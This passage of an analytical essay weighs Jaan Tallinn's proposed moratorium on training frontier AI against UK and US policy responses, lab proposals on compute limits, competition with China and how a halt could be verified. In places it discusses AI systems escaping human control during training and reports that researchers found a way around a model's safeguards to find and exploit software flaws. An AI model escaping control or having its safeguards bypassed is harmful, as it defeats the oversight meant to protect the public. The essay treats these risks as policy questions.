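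He also said, "I don't think any government on this planet has now realised" what will happen in those years unless governments act. The Express Tribune's *Anthropic investor warns AI could cause human extinction within years* (2026), a report from the Anadolu news agency, adds that he thinks policymakers are becoming more aware of the risks but that their responses lag behind the technology. Both remarks can be true if governments have noticed the danger but not how soon he expects it.

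The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 experts produced under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, gives less support to such a short timeframe. They concluded in February that existing systems lacked the abilities to escape human control permanently but were improving at relevant skills, such as working on their own. They also found that experts disagreed widely about how likely a loss of control is.

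AI has improved a lot since February, so this doesn't refute Tallinn. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, found that two OpenAI tools beat its hardest hacking test in five hours (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*). Skill at hacking would help an AI get out of a lab, but it is much weaker evidence that an AI could keep power stations and chip factories going without people, which Tallinn's case for extinction seems to require.

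He wants governments to temporarily halt the training of new models. Existing models would stay in use while governments and researchers develop stronger safeguards and study the risks of more advanced systems. Press reports of the interview don't specify how long the halt would last or who would enforce it. He probably means it to last until the safeguards are good enough, which would make the plan more like the 2025 prohibition than the 2023 pause.

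Dina also reports that Tallinn said of AI helping to build more AI, "That process needs to stop." A training moratorium would stop only part of it. Labs could still use their existing models to design better chips and training methods, then apply what they had learned when the moratorium ended. The first new models might then be a bigger advance than any before them. To prevent this, governments would have to restrict some AI research as well, or let training resume in small steps.

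No post by Tallinn about legislation can be traced on X, and neither can any notable reaction there to the interview.

### The model that the US government blocked

Tallinn told the BBC that the Trump administration had taken a step in the right direction by stopping the public release of one of Anthropic's most advanced models. The coverage doesn't name the model, but he was probably referring to June 2026, when the government restricted two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and the more powerful Mythos 5. Anthropic had separately decided to hold back an earlier version of Mythos that spring.

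ABC News' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that on 12 June, days after Anthropic unveiled the models, the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic said this forced it to take them down for everyone. The company traced the government's concern to Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards that let the model find software flaws and potentially exploit them.

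The government objected partly to Anthropic's conduct. Lawrence (2026), in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, reports that a senior official blamed the company's response to concerns about Fable 5. The restrictions had ended by 30 June. Fable 5 became widely available, and Anthropic restored Mythos 5 for a select group of government-approved American organisations.

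The episode is good evidence that a government can take a frontier model off the market within days, but weaker evidence that a government would support Tallinn's moratorium, because the block lasted only 18 days and was meant to prevent hacking. It also restricted who could use finished models, but not the training of new ones.

An executive order Trump signed that June has the same limitation. It set up a framework for the government to vet the most advanced systems for up to 30 days before public release, and ABC News reported that the order described participation as voluntary. Such vetting could catch a model that helps criminals, but it would come too late if a model could escape during training, as Tallinn fears.

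### Britain's answer

Jonathan Reynolds, Britain's business secretary, appeared on the same programme as Tallinn and rejected calls for a new law to slow or regulate frontier AI. He said it was "not as easy" as passing a law and watching the risks disappear (Corbett, 2026, *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*). He warned that Britain could lose access to the most advanced models if it passed one. He also opposed a legal requirement for independent tests before release, and said no country could pass such a law on its own.

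Reynolds has a reasonable case against Britain acting alone. Constantin reports that officials fear AISI could lose its early access to American models if Britain sets up a new regulator. Britain would then know less about the systems that worried it, while American companies carried on training them. Reynolds also thought that having rules but no companies to regulate was as bad as having all the companies and no rules.

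But Britain does have a lab to regulate, because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. A British law could reach many of the people who develop frontier models, even if Google could move some of the work abroad. Labour MP Liam Byrne argued that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. How much influence that gives Parliament depends on whether the labs would rather meet British rules or leave the market. They would probably accept an inexpensive safety test, but they would lose far more from a ban on training their next model than from losing British customers.

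Reynolds's argument is much weaker against an international moratorium. Reynolds applies nearly the same reasoning to countries that Tallinn applies to labs that stop alone, but treats it as a reason not to legislate, while Tallinn treats it as a reason to make everyone stop together. Other British officials wanted more than Reynolds did. In the days before the interview, Blaise Metreweli, the head of the foreign intelligence service MI6, called for testing before release to become the norm.

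### The labs and the sceptics

Some frontier labs want more oversight but don't go as far as Tallinn. The Express Tribune notes that Amodei and Altman have called for it, and International Business Times reports that Amodei spoke about the issue on the Monday before the interview but did not call for an outright moratorium. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed industry-wide limits based partly on how well a model predicts text before developers teach it specific skills.

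Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on 4 December that a limit on this measure alone could backfire. As Dina explains, the measure misses the gains from reinforcement learning, a later stage in which a model practises tasks such as coding and is rewarded for success. Kaplan argued that labs under such a cap would do more reinforcement learning, which may be riskier. He gave the example of OpenAI's o3, which was much stronger than GPT-4.5 at difficult maths even though it was worse at predicting text, with a loss of about 0.902 against 0.876 (lower is better).

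Tallinn's moratorium avoids this problem if it covers both stages. A law would then have to define what counts as a new model. A company could give an existing chatbot another month of reinforcement learning and call the result an update. But a strict definition might stop companies from fixing security flaws in models that people are still using.

Other critics question the motives behind such proposals. According to Dina's summary of the BBC's report, some see industry calls for rules as a way for the largest developers to protect their lead, and others see dire predictions as product hype. Daily Baltic reports that some ask why the industry can't regulate itself. Tallinn answers that the labs are racing each other.

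The point about protecting a lead is somewhat plausible, given Tallinn's stake in Anthropic. Hype is a less convincing explanation for him, because he was funding research on threats to humanity years before he invested in the company.

### China and verification

Eric Schmidt, who invested in Anthropic alongside Tallinn, opposed the 2023 pause because he thought it would "simply benefit China". Reynolds also described much of the race as great-power competition between the United States and China. If American labs were eight months ahead and Chinese labs kept working at the same speed, a six-month American pause would leave a two-month lead, but an open-ended moratorium would eliminate it within a year. Unless China stops too, the objection is stronger against what Tallinn wants now than against the 2023 letter. Chinese labs might also slow down somewhat if they had no new American models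 to learn from.

Tallinn has come closest to an answer by pointing to earlier restraint over nuclear weapons and human cloning, which the 2023 letter also cited as a technology that society had paused. Cloning is a weak precedent, because a country that gave it up lost little military power. A better reply follows from his view of the danger. If nobody can control the most advanced AI, the country that builds it first loses too, so both governments have a selfish reason to stop. But they have to believe this, and he says no government has yet realised what is coming.

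Cooperation with China may be possible. Daily Baltic reports that the head of MI6 thought working with China was necessary to keep AI under control. As an intelligence chief, she is unlikely to be naive about Chinese intentions, though she wasn't endorsing a moratorium.

Even willing governments would need to check that nobody was cheating. Large training runs are hard to hide. For example, a run of 10²⁶ calculations on chips that each manage 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second would need roughly 32,000 chips running for 90 days. Inspectors could probably find a data centre of that size from its power use and chip purchases.

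Working out what the chips are doing is harder. Under Tallinn's plan existing models stay in use, so inspectors couldn't simply check that large data centres were switched off. Reinforcement learning adds to the difficulty because much of it consists of a model answering questions, as it does for customers. Inspectors would probably need access to the companies' software and records, or chips that can report what they have been used for.

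A threshold based on computing power could also miss important models. Dina reports that, according to an Anthropic co-founder, most of the Claude models of 2026 used fewer than 10²⁶ calculations in training. California's frontier AI law uses that threshold, so a moratorium that copied it would have let Anthropic train most of that year's models. A lower threshold would cover more models, but inspectors would have to check more companies and smaller data centres, which are easier to hide.
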